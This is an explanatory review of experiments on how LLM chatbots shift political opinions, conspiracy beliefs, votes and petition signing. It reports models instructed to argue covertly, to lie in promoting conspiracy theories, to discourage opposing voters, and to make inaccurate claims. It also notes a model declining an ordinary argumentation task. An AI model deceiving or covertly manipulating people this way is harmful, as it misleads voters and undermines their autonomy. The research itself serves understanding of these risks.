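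| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on all participants | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Effect on those who had disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.1 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

Participants in the most persuasive conditions saw about seven inaccurate claims in a conversation, compared with about one in the average condition. Participants who initially disagreed changed their views more, partly because they started lower on the scale and could gain more points, whereas someone who starts at 90 can gain at most 10.

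A smaller American test produced shifts of a similar size. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested their models by having each argue against participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. One conversation moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations (SD) with DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5. The average shift of 15.2 points among British participants who had disagreed would be about 0.61 SD if British opinions have an SD of 25 points.

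A month after the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people who had talked with GPT-4o and found that 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect on their views remained. For an immediate effect of 9 points, that would leave between 3 and 4. The follow-up covered only GPT-4o and the participants who came back. Many participants had probably heard little about their issue during that month. The effect might fade faster in an election campaign, where opponents would be answering the same arguments every day.

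### Correcting and spreading false beliefs

Researchers have also used chatbots' persuasiveness to correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. They then had a three-round conversation with a chatbot, which either challenged the belief or, in the control group, discussed something unrelated (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *Talking to AI can reduce conspiracy beliefs*).

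The conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 percent of its starting level, so an average of 80 on a 100-point scale would fall to 64. Most participants therefore still leaned toward the theory afterwards. The reduction was still there two months later, so it lasted better than the changes in political opinion in the British study, possibly because the evidence against a conspiracy theory stays the same, while on a policy issue people can easily find good arguments for returning to their old view.

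Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier attempts at correction had failed because the counterevidence was too general. A believer who cites a particular detail about a building's collapse needs an answer about that detail, and an LLM can usually give one. Answering a person's specific evidence is different from adjusting a message to their age or party, so the success of these conversations is consistent with the small effect of personal details in the British experiments. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversations on 1,297 people, and the reduction in belief persisted under most of the changes.

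The result has also held up across studies. In November 2026, Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg, who all worked on the Science study, released the *AI Trials Observatory*, a living review of randomised trials on how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. They intend to update it as new trials appear. Velez and colleagues cite its average for conspiracy theories, a reduction in belief of 0.45 SD across nine trials. That looks similar to the effects on policy opinions, but the comparison is rough because trials that recruit only believers start with a narrower spread of opinion, which raises any effect given in SDs.

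*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports British trials with 2,858 people. Conversations with a chatbot about ordinary political questions increased belief in true information and reduced belief in misinformation as much as searching the internet did.

An LLM can also push beliefs away from the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. The models kept their usual safeguards but had permission to lie. They substantially raised belief when they argued for the theory and substantially lowered it when they argued against it, and arguing against it was not consistently more effective. Participants rated the models that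 promoted conspiracies as more informative, and trusted AI more afterwards.

Arguing against a conspiracy theory produced more large changes of mind than arguing for one, and a later correction could undo the effect of arguing in favour. When participants wrote mock social media posts, the conversations against conspiracy theories made the posts considerably more accurate, while those in favour had little effect on them.

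Telling the models to provide only accurate information made them far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, whereas the British study found that false claims added nothing to persuasion. The difference in subject can explain both results. A model arguing for or against a rent cap can find plenty of true statements to support either side, so it loses little by avoiding false ones. There is much less true evidence for a false conspiracy theory, so a model limited to accurate information has a weak case. Some models also refuse to promote conspiracy theories. GPT-5.2 almost entirely declined, even when its instructions allowed it to lie.

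## Experiments with conversations about candidates, votes and political action

Most voters know more about presidential candidates than about the average policy issue, and many have already made up their minds. Changing a vote should therefore be harder for a chatbot than changing an opinion on public sector pay. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, December 2025), Lin and colleagues tested this in three national elections and one state ballot measure.

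In August and September 2024, the researchers asked 2,306 Americans to rate their preference on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump). Participants named the policy or personal quality that mattered most to them in a candidate, then discussed it with a chatbot for three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes. For each participant, the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for Harris or Trump, gave it the participant's starting preference, and told it to be positive, respectful and fact-based.

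After talking with the pro-Trump chatbot, people were 2.9 points closer to Trump than those who had talked with the pro-Harris one. People moved most when the chatbot supported the candidate they opposed. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris after talking with the pro-Harris chatbot, and likely Harris voters moved about 1.5 points toward Trump after talking with the pro-Trump one. These two figures are before-and-after changes without a control group, so they are less reliable than the 2.9-point gap.

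The researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The table shows the gap between the groups that talked with opposing chatbots. For Canada and Poland, the table includes only conversations in which the chatbot had its standard instructions. The last column gives the gap in the share of people who said they would vote for each candidate if the election were that day.

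| Election | Participants | Gap in preference (points on the scale) | Gap in stated vote (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada | 766 | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, first round | 523 | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

Each gap combines the effects of two chatbots that pushed people in opposite directions. In Canada and Poland, each chatbot moved preference by about 5 points from its starting point. An advertising experiment usually compares one side's advertisement with a control group, so its result is fairly compared with half the gap. For the American stated vote, half the gap is 1.5 points for Harris and 1.1 for Trump, compared with 0.8 for the average presidential advertisement of 2020. Lin and colleagues conceded to a referee that the American effect was not much larger than that of advertisements.

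The ballot measure produced much larger shifts. In the week before the 2024 election, the researchers recruited 501 people in Massachusetts, where voters were deciding whether to legalise and regulate psychedelic substances. Among the 193 without a strong view, those who talked with a chatbot arguing for the measure ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those whose chatbot argued against it. Compared with a control group, strong opponents became 14.8 points more favourable and strong supporters 5.6 points less. There were only 99 strong opponents, so the shift among them could be as low as 6 points or as high as 24. The shifts were fairly specific to the subject, since views on legalising cannabis did not measurably change.

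### Votes, turnout and persistence

Nature published the referees' reports and the replies to them as a *Peer Review File*. One referee pointed out that a partisan whose preference moves from 100 to 98 would still vote the same way. Lin and colleagues replied that participants' stated votes changed by about as much as their preferences did. Another referee objected that the study tested many outcomes without correcting for their number. The researchers first answered that they had preregistered their main outcomes, but then added the correction. The main results still held after it, but one claim about the ballot measure no longer did.

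The American chatbots were also told to encourage their own candidate's supporters to vote and to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting. Encouragement raised the stated likelihood of voting by 2.4 points among Harris supporters and 2.6 points among Trump supporters. Discouragement had no detectable effect on either group. In Canada the chatbots did not significantly raise turnout intentions among their own candidate's supporters overall, and in Poland only the pro-Trzaskowski chatbot did.

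About six weeks after the American conversations, 84 percent of the participants answered again. Lin and colleagues report that roughly a third of the effect remained. They estimated how much of each person's change during the conversation was still there at the follow-up, rather than comparing the two randomly assigned groups. For every point a person had moved, 0.34 points remained, or 0.25 if everyone who did not return had gone back to their old view.

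When the researchers compared the two groups directly, the remaining gap in preference was about a quarter of the original and could have been due to chance. They argue that this comparison is too weak to detect such a small effect, and their own method recovered the true persistence in simulations. But the simulations assumed that every change between the first two answers came from the conversation. Real people also answer carelessly the first time and correct themselves eight minutes later, and those corrections would persist too. A lasting effect on preference is plausible, but the direct comparison does not establish it. The evidence from stated votes is mixed. People who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris, but the share choosing Trump was the same in both groups.

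Nobody knows how the participants voted. The researchers told them the purpose of the study before election day so that the study would not affect the election result.

The referees also worried that people who join a survey panel and agree to chat with an AI are easier to persuade than other voters. Lin and colleagues agreed, and added that getting a candidate's opponents to talk to a campaign's chatbot at all would be a major challenge. Nature Asia (2025) states that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, but the methods text that the researchers quoted to the referees says participants were told the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental". If the methods text is right, the results may overstate how persuasive a chatbot with a campaign's branding could be.

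### Why the American effect was smaller

Lin and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap between 3 points in the United States and 10 in Canada and Poland. Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump, and somewhat less about Harris, so a chatbot had little to add. The United States has a two-party contest, while Canadians and Poles had more candidates to choose from. The researchers also gave the American chatbots the confusing task of both winning over a candidate's opponents and discouraging them from voting in the same conversation. They dropped the second goal in the later experiments.

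The researchers tested none of these explanations, and the experiments differed in other ways too. For instance, half of the American conversations were about personal qualities, while all the Canadian and Polish ones were about policy. That explains only a little of the difference between countries. In the study's regression, American conversations about policy produced a gap of about 3.8 points, and those about personal qualities produced a gap of about 2. The gap in Canada and Poland was roughly 10. The choice of model probably doesn't explain much either, since the models used in Canada and Poland did not differ significantly from one another in persuasiveness.

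The explanation about prior knowledge has the most indirect support. Conversations about the ballot measure moved Americans far more than conversations about the presidential race did that same autumn, and most of them had probably thought little about the measure. In exploratory analyses, effects were also smaller among people who were more involved in politics. But familiarity is not the only difference between the two votes, because a ballot measure has no party label and no candidate to like or dislike. Many of the American participants also started at exactly 0 or 100, which left them no room to move in one direction. An experiment could settle the matter by comparing well-known and little-known candidates within one country, using identical instructions.

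### Chatbots barred from using facts

The Science study found that conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, but the researchers had not controlled the number of claims. Lin and colleagues came closer to a causal test in Canada and Poland by telling some of the chatbots not to use facts, evidence or reasoned argument. With this instruction, the gap between the two sides was 4.2 points instead of 10.0 in Canada, and 2.2 instead of 9.9 in Poland.

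The researchers instructed the chatbots to discuss a candidate's qualifications without mentioning any specific facts about the candidate or using critical thinking. One referee called this instruction "extremely lobotomizing" and doubted that it could produce anything meaningful. The researchers responded with samples of the chatbots' text. In one, the chatbot compares Mark Carney to a seasoned captain steering a ship through turbulent waters, and then to a skilled gardener. The text is coherent but seems unlikely to persuade anyone who had asked about the cost of living.

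The result is difficult to interpret because the samples show that the instruction, besides removing facts, sharply reduced the chatbots' attempts to answer objections in advance and to make people think through an argument. The experiment therefore establishes that facts and reasoning together account for much of the persuasive effect, at least compared with vague praise, but it can't separate the two. It also doesn't show how persuasive a well-told story about a real voter would have been.

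Two other changes in Poland did not make the chatbots significantly less persuasive. One was to use broadly appealing arguments instead of tailoring them to the participant, and the other was to remove the instructions about how to persuade. Vargiu and Nai, who refereed the article and then wrote a commentary on it, had asked whether the chatbots were polite and factual only because the researchers had told them to be. Without instructions about how to persuade, the chatbots used nearly the same strategies, apart from telling fewer stories.

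### Less accurate claims for right-leaning candidates

In all three countries, chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for the left-leaning one, even when told to stick to facts. Lin and colleagues measured accuracy by having a model from the AI search company Perplexity check the chatbots' messages against the web and score them from 0 to 100.

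The American difference was largest at the start of a conversation. In the study's regression, the estimated score for the first message was about 88 for the pro-Harris chatbot and 53 for the pro-Trump one. By the last message, the estimates were about 92 and 83. The difference also appeared when the researchers had 12 other models write statements for the two candidates, so it isn't specific to one company's product.

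The checker itself might lean left, so the researchers tested it in two ways. First, they had a Perplexity model rate 207 web articles that three professional fact-checkers had already assessed. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the fact-checkers' average, higher than the 0.62 among the fact-checkers. However, an average is easier to match than a single person, and the correlation with individual fact-checkers was 0.69. This was also a different version of Perplexity's model from the one that scored the American conversations. Second, they showed 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans a sample of 80 statements together with the checker's verdicts. On average, the raters agreed with every verdict, but only barely with some of them, and people who see a confident verdict first may just accept it.

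The published examples also show that the checker scored more than facts. It gave 20 out of 100 to a passage defending Trump's education policy, partly because the passage left out critics' arguments. It gave 0 to a passage praising Harris's transparency, labelling the passage subjective and heavily biased. A referee had asked whether a claim such as "Trump handled the pandemic well" can be accurate or inaccurate. If the checker treats one-sided praise as inaccurate, and does so more readily for one side, part of the measured difference in accuracy comes from how it scores opinions. Outsiders cannot easily check this by rescoring the conversations, because the researchers release the transcripts only on request, for fear that someone would use them to train more persuasive models.

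Still, a difference this large, in three countries and many models, is unlikely to come entirely from the scoring. Vargiu and Nai attribute it to imbalances in what the models "know". Models may have learned from more text, or more careful text, in favour of left-leaning candidates. Text supporting right-leaning candidates may also contain more false claims, which the models then repeat. Some errors come from outdated information. For example, the checker marked down a pro-Harris chatbot for stating that she supported Medicare for All, a position she had since abandoned. No experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations.

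The inaccuracies did not appear to make the chatbots more persuasive. The pro-Trump chatbot was no more persuasive than the pro-Harris one, and in the United States, conversations about policy were both more accurate and more persuasive than those about personal qualities.

### From opinions to petitions and donations

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did after a conversation, since saying how one would vote takes no effort. In two preregistered experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, 14,779 British adults talked for about seven minutes with a frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. Most of the models had instructions to persuade the participant to sign a real petition, without revealing that aim. The petitions called for changes such as proportional representation, a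 right to work for asylum seekers and better treatment of pigs. The control group talked with a model about a neutral subject, such as recycling.

Everyone could then sign the petition by opening a separate website, entering their name and email address, and agreeing to receive updates from the organisation behind it. Only people who finished all the steps counted as having signed.

| Outcome | Effect of the conversation |
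|---|---|
| Signed the petition, first experiment | +12.8 percentage points |
| Signed the petition, second experiment | +19.7 percentage points |
| Kept a donation with the organisation instead of moving it to another charity | +11.3 percentage points |
| Gave the organisation 25 pence of the researchers' money | +6.1 percentage points |
| Donated from their own bonus of £0.50 to £4 | +£0.08 |
| Clicked a button up to 100 times to raise money | +2.3 clicks |

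The effects were smaller for actions that required more of participants. The effect on signing a petition, which takes a minute, was large. Donations from participants' own money rose by only eight pence, and the effect on clicking was no longer significant once the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

Part of the effect on signing may have little to do with AI. The control group's conversation never mentioned the petition, while the treated group spent seven minutes on the cause and was asked to sign. A leaflet or a volunteer might have had some of the same effect. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed earlier petition experiments and found their own effects comparable to those of canvassing and direct messages, and often larger. However, the earlier experiments varied widely, and no group in this study met a human canvasser.

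The researchers found no significant correlation between how much a version of the chatbot changed opinions and how much it increased signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. These estimates are very imprecise because they are based on so few points. With eight strategies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

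The results for individual strategies are more convincing. Telling the model to give facts about the issue was among the best strategies for raising support for the petition, as in the Science study. In the second experiment, it was the least effective of the eight at getting people to sign, increasing signatures by 16.2 percentage points. The increase was 21.2 points when the model had people plan when and how they would act, 20.6 when it led them through a series of small commitments, and 23.7 when it could combine all the strategies. People who talked with the more informative versions reported learning more, and this reported learning predicted changes in opinion but not in signing.

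These comparisons are between versions of a chatbot, so they don't rule out that people whose opinions changed were more likely to sign. In an exploratory analysis, opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signatures came mostly from people who had, which may explain why the effects on opinions and signatures differed. Many supporters may simply never have got around to signing anything.

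The American election experiment found a similar pattern. Opponents changed their preference, and supporters said they were more likely to vote. Supporters are also easier for a campaign to reach, since they are the most likely to open its chatbot. Nobody knows whether they would do anything more demanding than sign a petition. Participants were paid to have the conversation, and nobody has yet measured whether such conversations lead people to vote.

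## Which models persuade most, and on which issues

It is hard to tell which model is most persuasive by comparing results from different experiments, because the participants, issues and instructions differ too. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested models from four companies in the same two survey experiments. The issues were whether the US should raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, and whether immigrants in the country illegally should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents.

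In August 2025, 12,988 people took part in the first experiment. The chatbots always argued for lower tuition and against a higher minimum wage, whatever the participant thought. The control group mostly watched an unrelated video. In the median conversation, the participant wrote 68 words and the chatbot wrote 614.

The second experiment, in November 2025, had 6,157 participants and used newer models from three of the companies. This time the chatbot took the opposite side from the participant.

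Participants rated their agreement with the policy on a five-point scale. The researchers also grouped these ratings into two categories, which for tuition were people who agreed at all and everyone else. The table shows the persuasive effects on this two-category measure, in percentage points.

| Side the chatbot argued | Claude | GPT | Gemini | Grok 4 | Campaign video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
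| August: for lower tuition | 22.4 | 19.0 | 20.9 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| August: against higher minimum wage | 15.9 | 11.7 | 14.1 | 12.7 | 5.9 (adjusted) |
| November: for lower tuition | 31.4 | 22.5 | 25.2 | 19.1 | not tested |
| November: against lower tuition | 7.1 | 9.1 | 5.2 | 4.9 | not tested |
| November: for higher minimum wage | 20.1 | 17.5 | 15.2 | 13.3 | not tested |
| November: against higher minimum wage | 16.2 | 14.0 | 13.4 | 10.2 | not tested |

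The August experiment used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the November experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Both also used Grok 4.

### Chatbots and campaign videos

In August, some participants watched a 43-second video of a person arguing for the lower tuition. The video raised support by 13.5 points, while the four chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 points, and the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

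The minimum wage comparison is weaker. A technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers moved those participants to the control group and used a result from their own earlier experiment, in which an advertisement against the increase had an effect of 9.7 points. They reweighted the earlier sample to resemble the new one, which lowered the estimate to 5.9. The chatbots' average effect was 13.6 points, about eight points larger than the advertisement's with the adjustment and four without it. The adjusted estimate also has half the standard error of the original, which is surprising because reweighting usually makes an estimate less precise.

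The earlier experiment, which used Claude 3.5, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Chen and colleagues conclude that newer models have overtaken campaign advertisements, but their direct evidence comes from one video on one issue. The video was unusually effective, with an effect many times the 0.8 points of the average presidential advertisement in 2020, probably because most people hold their views on college tuition rules less firmly than their views on presidential candidates.

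The chatbots also had far more time than the 43-second video, since a conversation could last more than eight minutes.

### How firm the ranking is

In November, Claude moved opinion by an average of 18.7 points across the four combinations of issue and side, compared with 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. Claude was also the most persuasive model on both issues in August. The Science study of British participants had likewise found xAI's Grok 3 less persuasive than OpenAI's best models.

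Only the gap between the most and least persuasive models, Claude and Grok, is reasonably certain. The August estimates have margins of error of two to three points, so Claude's lead over Gemini could be due to chance on either issue. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that Claude's lead over Grok is just large enough to rule out chance, and the lead is clearer on the five-point scale. In November, Claude was clearly ahead of Grok when arguing for the lower tuition and against the higher minimum wage. In the other two cases, the gap was within the margin of error.

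The ranking also doesn't hold on every issue. Grok 4 did slightly better than GPT-4.1 on the minimum wage in August, and GPT-5 did better than Claude at arguing against the lower tuition. Claude's overall lead over GPT-5 nearly disappears on the five-point scale, where their average effects were 0.58 and 0.56 points. The lead is larger when the scale is reduced to two categories because that measure counts only shifts across one particular line, and Claude produced more of those.

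Grok 4 was tested in both August and November, so it is a rough baseline for comparing older and newer versions of the other models. When the chatbots argued against the minimum wage increase, Claude's lead over Grok grew from 3.2 points in August to 6.0 in November, and Gemini's grew from 1.4 to 3.2. GPT went from 1.0 point behind Grok to 3.8 points ahead. Newer versions may therefore be somewhat more persuasive, but the November participants who heard these arguments all already favoured the increase, while the August sample included opponents.

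### Why information helped Claude and hurt GPT

Half of the chatbots received a simple instruction to persuade. The other half received the exact instruction that had worked best in the Science study, which was to lead with facts and evidence. The models ranked differently in persuasiveness depending on the instruction.

| Model | Simple instruction (percentage points) | Information instruction (percentage points) | Change on the five-point scale |
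|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +0.12 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.03 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +0.14 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | +0.06 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 | 13.7 | +0.17 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −0.24 |

In the November experiment, GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the simple instruction and the least persuasive with the information instruction. Claude was the most persuasive when results were averaged over the two instructions, so a campaign that wrote its own instruction could get a different ranking.

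Chen and colleagues report no overall advantage for information, contrary to the Science study, but the last column suggests that the two studies disagree less than this implies. The Science study's gain of 2.3 points out of 100 would be about 0.09 on a five-point scale, and most of the gains for Claude, Gemini and Grok are about that size or larger. OpenAI's models show losses, which cancel much of the other models' gains in the average.

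That exception is odd, because two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, had been most persuasive with the same instruction in Britain. The choice of issues can't fully explain it, since Claude and GPT argued about the same two. Newer models in general also don't seem to have stopped benefiting from the instruction. In the first of the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which included GPT-4.1, information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random mixture of other instructions. Those figures pool five models, so GPT-4.1 itself could still have been less persuasive with information.

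To look for a cause, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 mini read samples of conversations and propose persuasion strategies. GPT-5.2 then rated 4,790 of the November conversations from 1 to 5 on ten of those strategies. With the information instruction, GPT-5's rating for citing sources and numbers rose from 1.8 to 4.8. But GPT-5 also asked fewer questions about the participant's situation (its rating fell from 4.0 to 2.8), made fewer moral appeals and hedged more than any other model. Claude also cited more sources with the instruction, but asked questions almost as often as without it. GPT-5 may have interpreted the instruction as a request for a balanced briefing.

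The ratings cannot confirm this. The strategy most strongly associated with opinion change was urging the participant to act, for example by calling a state representative. Each extra rating point was associated with 0.38 more points of opinion change, and GPT-5 used this strategy less when told to use information. Multiplying 0.38 by the drop in GPT-5's rating gives a loss of 0.23 points, almost exactly the loss observed. But GPT-5 also gave fewer argumentative replies, which were associated with less persuasion, and the same calculation for those predicts a gain of 0.17 points. In both cases, the change in opinion may have influenced the strategy instead, because a chatbot is more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who has been persuaded and to rebut someone who hasn't.

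The election experiments by Lin and colleagues are easier to reconcile with these results because they stopped the chatbots from using facts. Removing facts could weaken an argument badly even if adding more facts to an ordinary argument does little.

### Newer models and company safety tests

The benchmark covers models from 2025. In March 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned participants in their second petition experiment to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4. The results were broadly consistent across the four models, so Grok's weakness at changing opinions may not extend to getting people to act.

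*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra with the information instruction on 1,500 British adults in July 2026. Among participants who saw no label or warning, support for the chatbot's position rose by 12.6 points out of 100. This is a before-and-after change, since everyone talked with the chatbot and there was no comparison group that didn't. The researchers had also picked issues on which earlier models were persuasive. The result shows that a recent OpenAI model can still persuade people with this instruction, but not whether a simple instruction would have worked better.

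Willingness to argue also varies by model and topic. In 5 of 10 trial runs before the experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra declined to argue for a flat tax "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals". It agreed every time after the researchers softened the wording. In the 2025 benchmark, models almost never refused, apart from one conversation in which Claude discussed both sides.

Models differ more on extreme topics. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade on plainly harmful topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all requests, including some about mass murder. The test did not measure effects on people.

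Some companies test persuasion as part of their safety reviews. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four areas of severe risk, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Google DeepMind (2026) says it bases its tests for manipulation, including those of Gemini 3 Pro, on the evaluations in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). These were experiments with people in the United States, Britain and India on public policy, finance and health. The researchers measured efficacy (whether the model changed beliefs and behaviour) separately from propensity (how often it used manipulative techniques).

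A company can find out whether its own model is dangerously persuasive by testing it alone, but ranking it against competitors requires giving them the same test. Velez and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, which are among the newest models covered here, on universal basic income. Neither model was included in a comparison across companies, so the 2025 ranking is not a reliable guide to the models now on sale.

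The Google DeepMind experiments also suggest that persuasiveness depends on the subject. According to Endigest, which publishes machine-written summaries, the models were least effective on health, and success in one domain did not predict success in another.

### Why some issues are easier than others

The Science study covers the largest set of issues, and its main results average over hundreds of political positions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used its data to choose 60 positions on which the chatbots had been persuasive. The adjusted effects for those 60 ranged from 10.1 to 21.3 points, and the weakest was at the 66th percentile of the 688 positions in the pool. About a third of all positions therefore had estimated effects of 10 points or more. Some of the variation between positions is probably due to chance, because each position would have only about a hundred conversations if they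 were split evenly.

It is harder to explain why persuasiveness varies across issues than to measure how much it varies. Researchers can randomly assign people to issues, but they cannot randomly assign how important or obscure an issue is. Any two issues differ in many ways at once, so most explanations are inferences from a few comparisons.

The side a model argues is the easiest factor to randomise, and the evidence on its effect is mixed. Chen and colleagues report that all models were more persuasive when arguing for the liberal position. In November, however, each participant's own opinion determined which side the chatbot argued, so the chatbots arguing for the lower tuition talked to a different group of people from those arguing against it. Conservatives may be easier to persuade on this question, or the models may argue the liberal side better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that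 the participants recruited or the issues chosen could also explain the result.

Their appendix gives another reason to doubt a general liberal advantage, which should have appeared on both tuition and the minimum wage. On the five-point scale, the pattern holds for tuition but reverses for the minimum wage, where all four models had larger effects when arguing against the increase. Claude moved supporters of the increase by 0.70 points and opponents by 0.41.

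The British data do not show a left-wing advantage either, and if anything point away from one. In each of 15 policy areas, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr selected the most persuasive Labour-leaning position, the most persuasive Conservative-leaning one, and the next two regardless of lean. Of the 30 positions chosen regardless of lean, 12 leaned Conservative, 8 leaned Labour and 10 were neutral. This is only a rough check, because the selection also penalised lopsided opinions and near-duplicates.

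Strength of prior opinion probably matters, but its apparent effect depends on how researchers measure change. Participants in the August experiment initially rated the minimum wage about 4.2 out of 5 on average, and tuition 2.8. Tuition looks much easier to shift on the two-way measure, at 20.3 points against 13.6 for the minimum wage, but the effects were close on the full scale, at 0.57 and 0.52. Many minimum wage supporters evidently softened without changing sides. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also found that people who were less supportive of a policy at the start thought of more counterarguments and felt angrier. No experiment here randomly strengthened or weakened people's opinions before the conversation.

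There is even less direct evidence that salience, meaning how much public attention an issue gets, affects persuasion. Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income partly because they expected its low salience to make persuasion easier, but they did not compare it with a prominent issue. Hackenburg and colleagues added two high-salience petitions to their second experiment, so that four of the eight were high-salience. The effect on signatures was larger than in the first experiment. However, the models and instructions had also changed, and signing depends more on mobilising supporters than on changing minds, so this result does not rule out an effect of salience on opinions.

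The best-supported explanation is that people are easier to persuade about unfamiliar issues. This fits the large shifts on the Massachusetts psychedelics measure and the small ones in the presidential race, although those two votes differed in other ways. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite experiments by Broockman and Kalla on the 2020 presidential election, which found that information persuaded voters more when it was about candidates they knew less about. Comparing candidates within one election removes many of the differences between issues, but these experiments did not use chatbot conversations.

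Researchers could randomise familiarity directly by giving half the participants the main arguments on both sides of an obscure issue a week before everyone talks with the same chatbot. If the prepared half changed their views less, unfamiliar facts would partly explain why people are easier to persuade on some issues. If both halves changed their views equally, something else would have to explain it, perhaps how much people care about the outcome.

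## Experiments with slant that users are not told about

In the persuasion experiments described so far, researchers told the model which side to argue. Most people who bring a political question to a chatbot want a law explained or a paragraph finished, not an argument, and nobody tells them if the reply is slanted. For that slant to change their views, it has to appear in ordinary conversation, and people have to respond to it.

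Some researchers left the model's own slant in place. Others used hidden instructions to impose a strong slant. This second method can show the possible effects of slant, but not how chatbots behave by default.

### Models that keep their own slant

For *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) recruited 935 registered US voters in May and June 2024, when Joe Biden was still running against Donald Trump. Participants divided 100 points between the two candidates to show how much they leaned toward each. Then 695 of them had a five-exchange conversation with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo, and divided the points again. The researchers counted anyone who gave a candidate more than 50 points as that candidate's voter.

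| | Before the conversation | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Biden | 317 | 333 |
| Trump | 312 | 301 |
| Neither | 66 | 61 |

Biden's lead grew from 5 people to 32, or from 0.7 to 4.6 percent of the sample. Only 36 people changed category, and 18 of them had started exactly in the middle. Each switch from Trump to Biden adds two people to the lead. Biden's own share of the sample rose by 2.3 percentage points.

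These figures compare answers before and after the conversations, and explaining one's politics to anyone might shift or harden an opinion. The study therefore included a control group of 240 people who wrote down their thoughts on the candidates' policies without talking to a model. Compared with this group, people gave Biden 1.5 more points after talking with Llama, 1.7 more with Claude and 2.3 more with GPT-4. The raw change among all chatbot users was 1.6 points, so the before-and-after comparison does not seem to have exaggerated the effect. The comparison with the control group is not fully randomised, because the researchers recruited most of that group on different days from the chatbot users. However, each person gave both answers in one sitting, so news had little chance to affect the change between them.

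A bigger reservation is that the models did not behave quite as they would for an ordinary user. They were not told to persuade, but a hidden instruction required every reply to include the model's "own subjective thoughts" on both candidates' policies, and OpenAI counts giving such opinions as a form of bias. When one participant complained that Biden was too passive, Claude answered that his measured approach "may be what the country needs to heal and move forward". This is close to advocacy, and the models' effect was about as large as that of the American chatbots that Lin and colleagues instructed to argue for a candidate.

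It is also unclear whether slant caused the shift. All three models favoured Biden in conversation, Llama the most and GPT-4 the least, so if slant was the cause, Llama should have moved people furthest. It did among people with no initial preference, raising Biden's average from 50 to 57 points, but there were only about 22 such people per model. But Claude and GPT-4 each moved Trump supporters by more than three points, and Llama by less than one. Some Trump supporters complained about the bias, and one wrote that the AI "sounded like a democrat". An obvious slant may put opponents off while a mild one persuades them, or the subgroups may be too small to rank the models. Ratings of Trump also rose after the conversations, though by less than ratings of Biden. No group talked with a balanced or pro-Trump model, so the study cannot separate the effect of slant from the effect of discussing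 the candidates with a polite, well-informed chatbot.

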